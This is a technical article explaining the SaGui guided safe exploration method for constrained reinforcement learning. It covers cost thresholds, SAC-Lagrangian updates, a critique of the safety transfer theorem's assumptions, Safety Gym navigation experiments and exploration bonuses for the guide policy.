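# Safe transfer from a guide policy to a student in constrained reward-free reinforcement learning

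## Background: costs, rewards and the transfer problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback on them. This works well in simulators, where a crash does no damage, but is poorly suited to a real robot, car or power network, because an untrained agent has to make its mistakes on real equipment. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that looks for ways to avoid this problem.

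*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) presents SaGui, short for "safe guide", a method that uses two policies, the rules by which an agent picks its actions. The first policy, the guide, learns in a laboratory or simulator to explore widely while avoiding danger, without knowing what task will follow. Once the task is known, the guide helps to collect experience in the real environment. The second policy, the student, learns the task from that experience, and its training pulls it towards the guide's behaviour until the student is safe by itself.

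### Rewards, costs and the constrained problem

At each step t, an agent observes the state s_t of its environment and chooses an action a_t. For a small wheeled robot, the state might be a set of distance readings and the action a motor command. The agent then receives a reward r_t, a number that is high when the action served the task, and enters a new state. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state.

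An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. Its return is the sum of its rewards, where the reward t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. An ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy.

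A designer could include safety as a penalty in the reward, but would then have to decide beforehand how much progress one collision is worth. Yang (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, objects that nobody can check the size of this penalty before running the algorithm, and that even a well-chosen penalty ignores the need to be safe during training. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent receives a cost c_t separate from the reward, and the designer sets a budget for that cost. In Yang's example of an electric car, the cost is the electricity that each action uses, and the budget is the capacity of the battery.

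Formally, a constrained Markov decision process is a tuple ⟨S, A, P, r, c, d, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and these depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The functions r and c give reward and cost, d is the safety threshold, and a further distribution ι supplies the starting states. The agent does not know P, r or c in advance. Its problem is to

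maximise E_π[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  subject to  E_π[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d.

The sum in the constraint is the cost-return. Q^c(s, a) is the cost-return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and Q^r(s, a) is the corresponding return.

A policy counts as safe if its cost-return is at most d. This is a weaker property than the word "safe" suggests, because the cost-return is an average over episodes. For example, if d = 5 and there is no discounting, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 40 in the tenth is safe, because its average cost is 4. Yang and colleagues also state that their constraint applies to episodes rather than steps, so an episode may contain a few unsafe actions. When they write that the real environment permits no safety violations, they mean that the average cost per episode must stay within d throughout training.

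Yang's thesis explains why constraining only the average cost can be hazardous. Because the environment and the policy are both random, individual episodes may exceed the threshold d with high probability even when the average stays within it, especially if the cost distribution has a long tail. Lowering d is a poor remedy, because even an extremely small threshold leaves the tail uncontrolled, and it is hard to work out how small d must be to rule out a given number of bad episodes. Other chapters of the thesis therefore constrain the conditional value-at-risk, roughly the mean cost over the worst share of episodes. The guide-and-student method does not use this stricter criterion.

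Discounting adds a complication of its own. People think of a budget in plain units, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode, while the algorithm estimates a discounted sum. Yang converts one into the other by assuming that the cost arrives evenly over an episode of T steps:

discounted threshold = d (1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ) T).

With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the factor is almost exactly one tenth, so a budget of 25 becomes 2.5 and a budget of 5 becomes 0.5. An algorithm that compared the discounted estimate with the original 25 would tolerate about 250 unsafe steps per episode, if they were evenly spread. Yang concedes that the assumption of evenly spread costs is not strictly correct, since episodes often begin without any cost, but expects the approximation to hold roughly because the algorithm applies it from every stored state, not only from the start of an episode.

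### SAC-Lagrangian

The guide and the student are both trained with SAC-Lagrangian. One part of this algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), in which one neural network, the actor, represents the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the return that follows from an action. These estimates let the actor improve before an episode ends. "Soft" refers to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the choice of actions is, which keeps the agent trying different actions. SAC is also off-policy, meaning it can learn from stored steps that a different policy chose. The student needs this because it learns partly from steps the guide chose.

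The other half is the Lagrangian method, a classical method of constrained optimisation that turns a constraint into a weighted penalty. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, combined the two for a four-legged robot called Minitaur. Falls could damage its motors, and each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than the walking attempt. They therefore limited the torso to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll, trained a second critic for this safety term, and used a multiplier to weight it against the walking reward. On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no human intervention and the third needed two manual resets, partly because a scheduler kept turning the robot back towards the middle of its training area.

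Ha and colleagues stated their constraint for every single time step. With only one multiplier for all steps, as Yang remarks, their implementation in fact enforced an average over time. Yang and colleagues apply the same machinery to the cost-return, and write the problem as

max over π, min over α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, of  f(π) − α e(π) − β g(π).

Here f is the expected return, g is the cost-return minus d, and e is how far the policy's entropy falls short of a required minimum H̄. The inner minimum enforces the constraints. If a policy's cost-return exceeds d, g is positive and increasing β can make the expression arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot attain the maximum. If the cost-return is below d, g is negative, the minimizing β is zero, and the cost term drops out.

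In practice nobody solves this exactly. The agent acts, stores each step (state, action, reward, cost and next state) in a memory called the replay buffer, and repeatedly draws a batch of stored steps to make small corrections:

1. The cost critic moves its estimate Q^c(s, a) towards c + γ Q^c(s′, a′), where s′ is the stored next state and a′ an action that the current policy would take there. The estimate thus consists of the cost observed at once plus the discounted estimate of everything later.
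2. The reward critic moves Q^r(s, a) towards r + γ [Q^r(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]. The logarithmic term is the entropy bonus: an action that the policy rarely takes has a low probability, and minus its logarithm is large.
3. The actor shifts probability towards actions with a high value of Q^r(s, a) − α log π(a|s) − β Q^c(s, a).
4. The entropy weight α rises if the policy is less random than H̄ demands and falls if it is more random.
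5. The safety weight β rises if the estimated cost-return exceeds d and falls if it is below d.

The guide's α is fixed, so its training always rewards randomness. The student's α is learned and serves only to keep the policy's entropy at or above the minimum H̄, so the student can settle into more deterministic behaviour.

The algorithm adjusts β through an unrestricted number θ, setting β = softplus(θ) = log(1 + e^θ), which is positive for every θ. Each update changes θ by one gradient descent step on the loss β (d − Q^c), averaged over the batch. For example, if d = 5, the cost critic's estimates average 9 in the same units, θ = 0 and the step size is 0.1, then β starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. Softplus has slope 0.5 at θ = 0, so the gradient is 0.5 × (5 − 9) = −2. The update raises θ to 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and β to log(1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.80.

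A change of this size can alter which action the actor favours. Suppose a risky action has an estimated return of 10 and an estimated cost-return of 9, while a more careful action has 6.2 and 4. Ignoring entropy, the risky action scores 10 − 0.69 × 9 = 3.76 before the update and the careful one scores 3.43. After the update, the scores are 2.82 and 3.01, so the actor starts to shift towards the careful action. If the average estimate then drops to 3, the next update lowers θ to 0.09 and β to 0.74, which reduces the penalty on cost. Real training moves more slowly. Yang and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.001, at which a plain gradient step like the one above would raise β by only 0.001, so going from 0.69 to 0.80 would take about a hundred steps.

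SAC-Lagrangian adjusts the weight β using the cost critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the danger, β falls while the policy is still unsafe. A critic trained from scratch also has no information about a hazard until the agent has run into it and stored the cost. A policy trained from scratch this way is therefore safe at the end of training if all goes well, although Yang and colleagues note that it may be unsafe before then. This does not matter in a simulator, but on a real machine it is the main problem, and the only way to avoid it is to start with some knowledge of the dangers.

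### Source task, target task and the three steps

SaGui's setting combines transfer learning and reward-free learning. Transfer learning uses experience from one task, the source, to speed up learning in another, the target. In reward-free learning, the agent explores before anyone has specified a reward, and should adapt quickly once it receives one. In the constrained version, the agent still observes costs while it explores. Earlier research on this version, by Miryoosefi and Jin and by Savas and colleagues, dealt with small problems whose states fit in a table, or with linear problems. Yang and colleagues, who developed SaGui, work with neural networks and continuous movement.

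The combination reflects a common situation in engineering. A laboratory can often tell a robot what is dangerous long before the customer has said where the robot should go. Yang and colleagues define the source task accordingly as

M_source = ⟨S_source, A, P_source, ∅, c_source, d_source, ι_source, γ⟩,

with an empty slot in place of the reward, and the target task as

M_target = ⟨S_target, A, P_target, r, c_target, d_target, ι_target, γ⟩.

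The source and target tasks have the same actions, but their states may differ. A state mapping Ξ converts each target state into a source state by dropping information irrelevant to safety, which lets the guide act in the target task. The agent is allowed to exceed the safety threshold while training in the source task, but not in the target task.

The method transfers the guide policy π_G from the source task to the target task. Yang mentions transferring a learned reward function or a model of the environment's dynamics instead, but follows earlier work in judging an exploration policy easier to transfer, given that the environment may change. The thesis argues for safety during training because many real problems lack a sufficiently faithful simulator, yet training the guide requires a source task with faithful costs. These two positions are in some tension, and are compatible only if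 a laboratory can reproduce the dangers of the target task even where it cannot reproduce the task as a whole.

The method has three steps:

1. Train the guide in the source task to explore within the safety threshold, and transfer it to the target task.
2. Distil the guide into a student policy π_S, which means rewarding the student for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose, in addition to the reward of the target task.
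3. Compose a behaviour policy π_b, which decides at each step whether guide or student acts while the agent collects data.

Yang compares this to how children learn. A child copies what adults do in dangerous situations, which corresponds to distillation, and also explores freely while an adult watches and steps in before something bad happens, which corresponds to composition. A separate student is necessary because the guide has never observed the goal. An agent that knows only its own position and that of a threat can stay away from the threat, but no policy based on those two positions will take it to a particular destination. Keeping the guide and student separate also lets one guide serve any number of students with different goals.

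The work went through several versions. Yang, Simão and colleagues presented *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* in May 2022 at the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop (ALA 2022). That version used one safety threshold for both the source and target tasks and compared the method with four other training procedures. A revised version is the fifth chapter of the thesis for which Yang received a doctorate from Delft University of Technology on 23 June 2023. (In the thesis, β is the entropy weight and ω is the safety weight.) *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* followed at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI 2023). Like the thesis chapter, it uses separate thresholds for the two tasks and compares the method with five others. It also gives a proof that a policy safe in the source task stays safe in the target task. The 2022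 introduction says the method "almost completely prevents" violations in the target task, whereas the 2023 summary of results says without qualification that it does not violate the constraints.

### Measuring a transfer

Judging whether a guide helped requires comparing the student with an agent trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues adapt two measures of return from ordinary transfer learning and add two measures of safety.

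The safety jump-start is the amount by which the agent with prior knowledge starts target training closer to the safety threshold than the agent learning from scratch. Suppose the threshold d is 25 and the agent learning from scratch begins with a cost-return of 70. If the agent with a guide begins at 40, its safety jump-start is 30. If it begins at 20, below the threshold, the jump-start is 45, not 50, because the definition then counts only the reduction from 70 to d. The definition refers to "the first episodes" without specifying how many.

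Time to safety is the difference in how many interactions the two agents need before their cost-return falls to the threshold. If one agent is safe from the start, this equals the number of interactions the other needs to become safe.

The return jump-start is the advantage in return at the start of target training. Time to optimum is the difference in the number of interactions needed to reach the best performance. Yang and colleagues aim to make the safety jump-start as large as possible, ideally so that no violation occurs, and to shorten the time to optimum.

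In the workshop version, Yang and colleagues state that, where safety is critical, return may decide only between agents that have not violated the constraint. An agent with a dangerous start is therefore excluded, even if it then reaches the goal quickly. The rule is sensible, but it makes the comparison depend heavily on the threshold d, because a small difference in cost near d can determine whether an agent is excluded or judged on return alone.

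Neither safety measure adds up the cost over the whole of training. Two agents may start at the same cost-return and become safe after the same number of interactions, even though one incurred far more cost in between. The measures also leave out the interactions needed to train the guide. Yang and colleagues defend this omission by pointing out that one guide can serve many target tasks, so the number of guide-training interactions per task falls as tasks are added. This argument does not apply to a guide that serves a single target task, and comparing total training effort could then give a different result.

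### Three navigation tasks

The experiments take place in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019 for testing whether agents respect safety constraints while they learn. A robot moves on a flat map towards a goal area, among hazards (dangerous zones on the floor) and vases (objects it should not touch). The tasks are harder because the robot does not know its own coordinates. It locates other things relative to itself with a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance and direction. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal, plus a fixed bonus for reaching it. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

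Yang and colleagues built three versions of increasing difficulty:

| | Static | Semi-dynamic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | point | car | point |
| Obstacles | one hazard | four hazards, four vases | eight hazards, one vase |
| Changes from episode to episode | robot's start | robot's start, goal | robot's start, goal, hazards, vase |
| Safety threshold d | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| d as a share of 1,000 steps | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
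| Units in each of two network layers | 32 | 64 | 256 |

In the static task, the agent can in effect memorise one route around one hazard. In the semi-dynamic task, the obstacles are fixed, so the policy can memorise where they are, but it must reach a new goal each time. In the dynamic task, nothing is fixed, so the policy has to react to the lidar readings.

The thresholds make most sense as a number of unsafe steps per episode, and the published curves support this reading. In Yang's plot for the static task, the cost axis runs up to 300. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, a discounted sum cannot exceed 100, so the curves must show undiscounted totals. A policy that just meets the threshold in the dynamic task is therefore in contact with something it should avoid for an average of 25 steps per episode, and still counts as safe. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the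 hazards represent. It would be a nuisance if they were cardboard boxes, but even one collision with a pedestrian would be unacceptable.

In all three tasks, the source task is the target arena without a goal. A target state has the form [x_c, x_r], where x_c contains the lidar readings of hazards and vases and the other signals that matter for safety, and x_r contains the lidar reading of the goal. Source states consist of x_c alone, so the state mapping deletes x_r. In the dynamic task, for example, the guide practises among eight hazards and a vase whose positions change every episode, with no goal to reach and no reward for reaching one. The student then enters the same kind of arena, with the same dangers and the same threshold of 25, but also has to reach a goal.

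## When a policy that is safe in the laboratory stays safe outside it

The guide can act in the target task only through the state mapping Ξ, which in the navigation tasks deletes the goal reading:

Ξ([x_c, x_r]) = [x_c].

The transferred guide chooses action a in target state s with probability π_G(a | Ξ(s)). If the lidar shows a hazard one metre ahead, these probabilities are the same whether the goal is three metres to the left or to the right, because Ξ maps both states to the same value.

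Whether the guide stays safe after the transfer depends on whether the deleted information bears on safety. Yang and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, any policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task. The core of the argument is sound, but it has two faults that can be repaired. One assumption, as printed, is too strong to hold even in the navigation tasks, and the proof uses "safe" in a stricter sense than the rest of the paper does.

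### Building the source task by averaging

In practice, the laboratory exists before anyone knows the target task. For the proof, Yang and colleagues go in the opposite direction and derive the source task from the target task. Each source state x stands for a group of target states, namely all those that Ξ turns into x. Every target state s in the group has a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, and the weights in a group add up to 1. The source task then has the costs and transition probabilities

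c_source(x, a) = Σ w(s) c_target(s, a)

P_source(x′ | x, a) = Σ w(s) Σ P_target(s′ | s, a),

where s runs over the group of x and s′ over the group of x′. For example, suppose a group contains two target states with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and driving forward costs 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second. In the source task, driving forward then costs 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26.

This construction comes from the theory of state abstraction, which studies how to shrink a decision problem by treating several states as one. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the weights are fixed, whereas the actual mixture of states behind a given reading depends on what the agent did earlier. The averaged task can therefore differ completely from what the agent experiences.

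Suppose a warehouse robot's goal is a loading bay where forklifts wait just outside sensor range. With the same hazard readings, driving forward has an average safety cost of 0.1 far from the bay and 0.5 near it. If the source task gives these two cases weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its average cost for driving forward is 0.14. For a delivery robot that gets half of these readings near the bay, the average is 0.3.

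Congeduti and Oliehoek also give a condition under which the weights make no difference. From every state in a merged group, each action must give the same immediate reward and the same probability of reaching each group, so that every average is taken over equal numbers. With costs in place of rewards, the navigation tasks plausibly meet this condition, since the robot's next contact with a hazard depends on the obstacles and the motor command, neither of which the goal's position affects. The warehouse does not meet it, because there the goal reading contains information about danger that the hazard readings lack.

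### The three assumptions

The first assumption is that the source and target tasks have the same actions, so that the robot can carry out whatever the guide chooses. The second is that d_source ≤ d_target, meaning that the laboratory is at least as strict as the real environment. The third concerns Ξ and is called Q^c-irrelevance:

if Ξ(s) = Ξ(s′), then Q^c_π(s, a) = Q^c_π(s′, a), for all target states s and s′, all actions a and all target policies π.

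In words, Ξ may merge two states only if they have the same cost-return after every first action, whichever policy the agent follows afterwards.

Yang and colleagues adapt this condition from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, who sorted abstractions by what they preserve. The same three researchers summarise the classification in a short paper on transfer, Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. It has five kinds:

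| What the abstraction preserves | Best policy of the smaller problem is also best in the original |
|---|---|
| One-step rewards and transitions | yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes |
| The best action only | not always |

Q^c-irrelevance is the second kind, with costs in place of rewards. The kinds below it preserve facts about the best policy, which for costs would be the policy that incurs the least cost. They would be no use for a guide, which is usually a different policy because it explores and may use its whole cost budget. The guide's cost-return has to carry over too.

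Walsh and colleagues wanted to transfer the abstraction itself, so they also proposed a way to find it. Their algorithm solves a sample of source tasks, checks which features of the state matter in each, and keeps every feature that mattered at least once. They warn that this may miss a necessary feature if the sample is small or the target task is unusual. Yang and colleagues take Ξ as given. This is reasonable when the designer can see that a goal marker on the floor is harmless, but in the warehouse someone would first have to notice that the forklifts gather at the bay.

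### The lemma and the theorem

From the first and third assumptions, Yang and colleagues derive a lemma: for every source policy π, every target state s and every action a,

Q^c_source(Ξ(s), a) = Q^c_target(s, a),

where the agent follows π directly in the source task and through Ξ in the target task. The guide therefore has exactly the same cost-return in both.

The proof uses a hybrid process, a technique from *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017). In this process, the agent spends its first T steps in the source task and all later steps in the target task. The aim is to show that the cost-return of this process, Q_T, equals the target cost-return for every T.

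1. For T = 0, the agent is in the target task from the beginning, so there is nothing to prove.
2. For T = 1, the agent takes one averaged step and then continues in the target task. Q_1(x, a) is therefore the weighted average of Q^c_target(s, a) over the states s in the group of x. By irrelevance these values are all equal, and since the weights add up to 1, the average equals each of them.
3. For larger T, assume that the claim holds for T − 1. Q_T consists of the averaged cost of one step plus γ times the expected value of Q_{T−1} afterwards. Replace Q_{T−1} by the target cost-return, which the assumption allows, and write out the averages. The result is again a weighted average of Q^c_target(s, a) over the group, so the argument of step 2 applies.

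The source task is the case in which the switch never happens. The printed proof covers only finite T, but extending it to this case takes one short step. Costs in the navigation tasks lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the costs after step T add at most 100 × 0.99^T to the discounted total. This bound is about 0.004 for T = 1,000 and shrinks to zero as T grows.

Given the lemma, the theorem takes one line. If a policy is safe in the source task, then

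Q^c_target(s, a) = Q^c_source(Ξ(s), a) ≤ d_source ≤ d_target,

so the policy is safe in the target task as well. The workshop version of 2022 made the same claim without a proof, and Yang and colleagues supported it there by citing an earlier paper by Simão, Jansen and Spaan.

In practice, merged states are seldom exactly alike. Abel and colleagues showed that, for the best policy, if merged states differ in value by at most ε, the values in the smaller and the original problem differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The same proof by induction works for the cost-return of a fixed policy that acts through Ξ. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε, so a discrepancy of 0.01 between merged states could add as much as 1 to the guide's cost-return.

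In the dynamic task, the discounted threshold is 2.5, so a designer could allow for an error of 1 by training the guide to a source threshold of 1.5, which the second assumption permits. In the static task, the discounted threshold is 0.5, and no source threshold is low enough to allow for such an error. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. Still, it gives a reason to set a stricter threshold in the laboratory than in the target task. Yang and colleagues trained the guide with the same threshold that the student later had to meet.

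### Which policies the irrelevance condition has to cover

As printed, the third assumption covers all target policies, including those that observe the goal, so it is false in the case Yang and colleagues designed Ξ for.

Take two target states with identical hazard readings. In the first the goal lies ahead of the robot, and in the second it lies behind. The robot begins with a neutral step, such as waiting, which costs nothing and leaves all readings unchanged. It then either drives forward, at an average cost of 0.2, or brakes, at a cost of 0, and the episode ends. (The neutral step is necessary because Q^c(s, a) fixes the first action, so the policy has its first choice only at the second step.)

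A guide that does not observe the goal and drives forward half the time has a cost-return of 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.099, whether the goal is ahead or behind. A goal-seeking student drives forward when the goal is ahead, with a cost-return of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, and brakes when the goal is behind, with a cost-return of 0. Ξ merges these two states, so the printed condition requires the student's two cost-returns to be equal.

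The danger is the same in both states. The student's cost-returns differ because the student uses the information that Ξ deletes. This can happen whenever the goal reading persists from one step to the next and the robot's choices affect its costs, which is true of almost any navigation task. Taken literally, the third assumption would therefore exclude nearly every application of the method.

The lemma still holds if irrelevance is assumed only for target policies that depend on the state solely through Ξ, rather than for all target policies. The lemma concerns only source policies, and a source policy applied through Ξ has the same action probabilities in all merged states. The proof uses irrelevance in step 2 and at the end of step 3, both times for the policy under discussion, so the weaker assumption is enough for every line. For one particular guide, the condition need only hold for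 that guide, but a designer who has not yet trained the guide would need it for every policy that training might produce.

The missing restriction is called π-irrelevance in the literature on policy evaluation. In *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States*, Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024) estimate how well a policy would perform from data that another policy collected. They call an abstraction π-irrelevant if the policy π has the same action probabilities in any two states that the abstraction merges together, and they require this so that the policy's values are well defined on the merged states. The guide meets this requirement by construction, but a student that responds to the goal does not.

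With this restriction, the third assumption becomes plausible for the navigation tasks. If each action has the same cost in all states merged into one group, and the same probability of leading to each group, as in Congeduti and Oliehoek's condition, then every policy that acts through Ξ has the same cost-return in all of those states. The warehouse still violates the assumption, because even a guide that ignores the goal is in more danger near the forklifts.

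### Safe on average and safe from every state

The definition of a safe policy limits only its average cost-return, but the proof of the theorem assumes that Q^c_source(x, a) ≤ d_source for every state x and action a, including states the policy would normally avoid and actions it would never choose.

The navigation tasks do not meet this stricter condition. A robot standing in a hazard immediately incurs a cost of 1, whatever it does next. This exceeds the discounted thresholds of the static task (0.5) and the semi-dynamic task (0.8), so no guide could meet the condition in either task. In the dynamic task, a robot that needs three steps to leave a hazard incurs a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, which exceeds that task's threshold of 2.5.

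A weaker version of the theorem avoids this difficulty. The lemma holds for each state separately, so it also holds on average over the starting states. If the readings at the start of an episode have the same distribution in the laboratory as in the target task, the guide's average cost-return is the same in both. A guide that is safe on average in the laboratory is then safe on average outside it, as the definition requires. Engineers can also check that the guide is safe on average in the laboratory by running many episodes there and averaging the cost.

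The starting distributions must also match, which the three assumptions do not mention. The construction of the source task should ensure this, but the printed formula contains a slip. It sets the probability of starting in x to Σ w(s) ι_target(s). Suppose the target task has only two starting states, each with probability 0.5, and Ξ merges them with weights of 0.5 each. The source task would then start in the merged state with probability 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, even though it has no other starting state. Leaving out the weights gives the correct value of 1.

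A change in starting states alone can make a safe guide unsafe. A guide might have a cost-return of 0.2 when it starts on open floor and 1.2 when it starts between hazards. If nine in ten laboratory episodes begin on open floor and the rest between hazards, its average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is within a threshold of 0.5. If the real robot starts between hazards half the time, the average rises to 0.7 and the guide is unsafe. The stricter premise would rule this out, because a policy that is safe from every state is safe from any mixture of starting states.

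This is a practical concern for SaGui, because under the control-switch rule the guide takes over mid-episode, just after a cost has occurred. Yang and colleagues reply that they train the guide to keep Q^c below d in the states stored in its replay buffer, so it should stay within the threshold even when it starts from an unsafe step. But the safety weight β responds to the average Q^c over a batch of stored states, and that average can be low even when Q^c is high in the few states where the guide is most likely to take over.

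### The student, the mixture and a changed environment

Even after both repairs, the theorem applies only to the guide, or to another policy that acts through Ξ. The student's actions depend on the goal, so no source policy corresponds to it and its cost-return cannot be measured in the laboratory. Suppose both thresholds are 0.1 in the example with the neutral step. The guide's cost-return is 0.099, so it is safe. The student's average is also 0.099 if the goal is ahead in half of the episodes, but if the goal is ahead in three-quarters of them, the average is 0.75 × 0.198 ≈ 0.149 and the student is unsafe. The student's safety therefore depends on where the goals are, which nobody knew when the guide was trained.

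The behaviour policy π_b is not covered either, because it also depends on the goal reading once the student chooses some of the actions. Bounding its cost requires a separate argument about how often and in which states the student acts.

Finally, the lemma applies only if the laboratory has the same costs and dynamics as the target task, apart from the averaging. If the real floor is more slippery and the cost of driving forward rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the guide's cost-return rises from 0.099 in the laboratory to about 0.124, above the safety threshold of 0.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the source task may provide no useful safety information if the cost function or the distribution of trajectories changes, and they recommend other methods for such cases. Guaranteeing safety under uncertain dynamics requires a different theorem, in which the guide must be safe across a range of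 possible environments.

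## Training the guide without a reward

The transfer argument requires only that the guide be safe in the source task, and the easiest way to be safe is to stand still. A robot that starts on open floor and never moves has a cost-return of 0, so it meets every threshold, and it stays safe in any target task with the same dangers. But it is of little use to a student, because its data repeat the same lidar readings and a student that imitates it learns not to move.

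SAC-Lagrangian, the algorithm that trains the guide, would tend towards such a policy if it received only costs. Without a reward or an entropy bonus, the actor maximises only −β Q^c(s, a). The softplus function keeps β above zero, so the actor keeps shifting probability towards actions with lower expected cost even after the cost-return has fallen below d. All policies within the threshold are equally good in theory, because they all have a return of zero, but training favours the most cautious of them. The guide therefore needs some substitute for the reward.

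### Random actions

The simplest substitute is the entropy bonus. Yang and colleagues call the resulting guide MaxEnt. They set the reward to zero everywhere and solve

maximise E[ Σ γ^t α H(π(s_t)) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d,

where H(π(s_t)) is the entropy of the guide's choice of action in state s_t. MaxEnt thus acts as randomly as the threshold allows. On open floor it can try any motor command, and near a hazard it has to be more selective.

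A policy can act randomly and still explore little. Suppose a robot in a long corridor moves one unit left or right at each step. Its action entropy is highest when it picks each direction with probability 0.5. Its root-mean-square distance from the start after n such steps is √n, or about 32 units after 1,000 steps. A robot that always goes right has an action entropy of zero but ends up 1,000 units away. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that high-entropy policies may explore little, especially when states and actions are continuous.

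### The displacement bonus

The guide that SaGui actually uses also receives a reward for moving. The designer first chooses a function f that extracts some features from a state, and a distance δ between two sets of features. The bonus is the expected distance between the current features and the next ones:

r^δ(s_t, a_t) = E[ δ(f(s_t), f(s_{t+1})) ].

The function f may select a few dimensions of the state or be a learned representation. In the navigation tasks, the bonus is how far the robot moves in one step.

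Here δ measures the distance the robot travels across the floor. If it compared raw lidar readings instead, the robot could earn a bonus by spinning on the spot, because every hazard would appear in a new direction at each step. The robot does not know its own coordinates, so it cannot calculate this distance directly, but a simulator can calculate the bonus from the robot's true position while the policy still receives only lidar readings.

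Training then follows the usual SAC-Lagrangian loop, except that the program stores the displacement δ(f(s), f(s′)) at each step in place of a reward, so the reward critic learns to estimate future displacement. This single observed distance replaces the expectation in the formula.

Only the trained actor is transferred to the target task. The student has to train a new cost critic, although the guide's critic has already learned how dangerous each situation is.

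Yang and colleagues introduce the bonus as a way to motivate the agent to visit novel states. However, it depends only on the current state and action, so crossing a patch of floor for the thousandth time earns as much as crossing it for the first. Compare two paths of ten one-metre steps in a room ten metres wide:

| | Crossing the room | Going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in metres | 0, 1, 2, …, 10 | 0, 1, 0, 1, …, 0 |
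| Total displacement | 10 | 10 |
| Discounted displacement (γ = 0.99) | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Different positions visited | 11 | 2 |

The safety constraint can make going back and forth score higher than crossing. If a hazard in the middle of the room adds 1 to the discounted cost, and β is 0.7, crossing scores 9.56 − 0.7 = 8.86, while going back and forth on open floor still scores 9.56.

In practice, momentum and the entropy bonus both counteract this. A robot with mass has to brake before it can reverse, so it covers more distance on a long run or a curve, although driving in circles would also avoid braking. The entropy bonus keeps randomly changing the robot's direction, and random movement with long steps takes it far. A random walk of n steps of length L typically ends about L√n from its start, so after 1,000 steps the robot in the corridor would be about 158 units away with steps of 5 units,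 compared with 32 with steps of 1 unit. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that larger steps and policy entropy together improve exploration significantly, although they concede that the bonus "does not explicitly promote exploration".

### Comparing the two guides

To isolate the effect of the displacement bonus, Yang and colleagues trained guides with and without it and plotted their paths in the static and semi-dynamic tasks. The obstacles in these tasks stay in the same places, so paths from many episodes fit on one map. MaxEnt, the guide without the bonus, was safe but stayed within a limited space, while the guide with the bonus covered a larger area. Videos from the dynamic task show the same difference. Yang and colleagues compared the guides by eye and did not measure how much of the floor each one covered.

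A second experiment, in the static task, tested whether wider coverage helps the student. The student collected data safely with either guide, but needed fewer interactions to find a high-performing policy with the displacement guide. The student only has to find one good route in that task, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bonus helps when the goal and the hazards move.

Both experiments also compare the displacement guide with a weak alternative. Covering the arena is not an explicit objective of either guide. Yang and colleagues leave more sophisticated exploration methods to future work and treat training a guide efficiently as a separate research problem.

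### Rewarding coverage directly

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, take up that problem. CEM stands for constrained entropy maximisation, and the entropy in question is that of the states the guide visits, rather than that of its actions. Let ρ be the distribution of states over an episode of T steps, averaged over all the steps. The guide's problem is then

maximise H(ρ)  subject to  E[ Σ c_t ] ≤ d.

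The costs are undiscounted, so a budget of 25 unsafe steps stays 25 and needs no conversion.

State entropy distinguishes the two paths, which displacement could not do. The robot that crosses the room spends equal time in each of 11 positions, so its entropy is ln 11 ≈ 2.40. The robot that goes back and forth spends equal time in each of two positions, so its entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot maximise this quantity directly, because no fixed reward for each state expresses it. The amount a visit to a state adds depends on how often the policy already goes there. Many earlier exploration methods avoided this problem by giving a temporary bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Yang and Spaan object that such bonuses affect learning but not the final policy. That may suit an agent that will soon receive a real reward, but not a guide, because the guide's final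 policy is what transfers.

#### Estimating entropy from neighbours

Calculating H(ρ) exactly requires the full distribution of states, which is hard to model when a state contains dozens of numbers. CEM instead estimates H(ρ) from the distances between visited states. An earlier exploration algorithm, MEPOL, used the same estimate and was introduced in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020).

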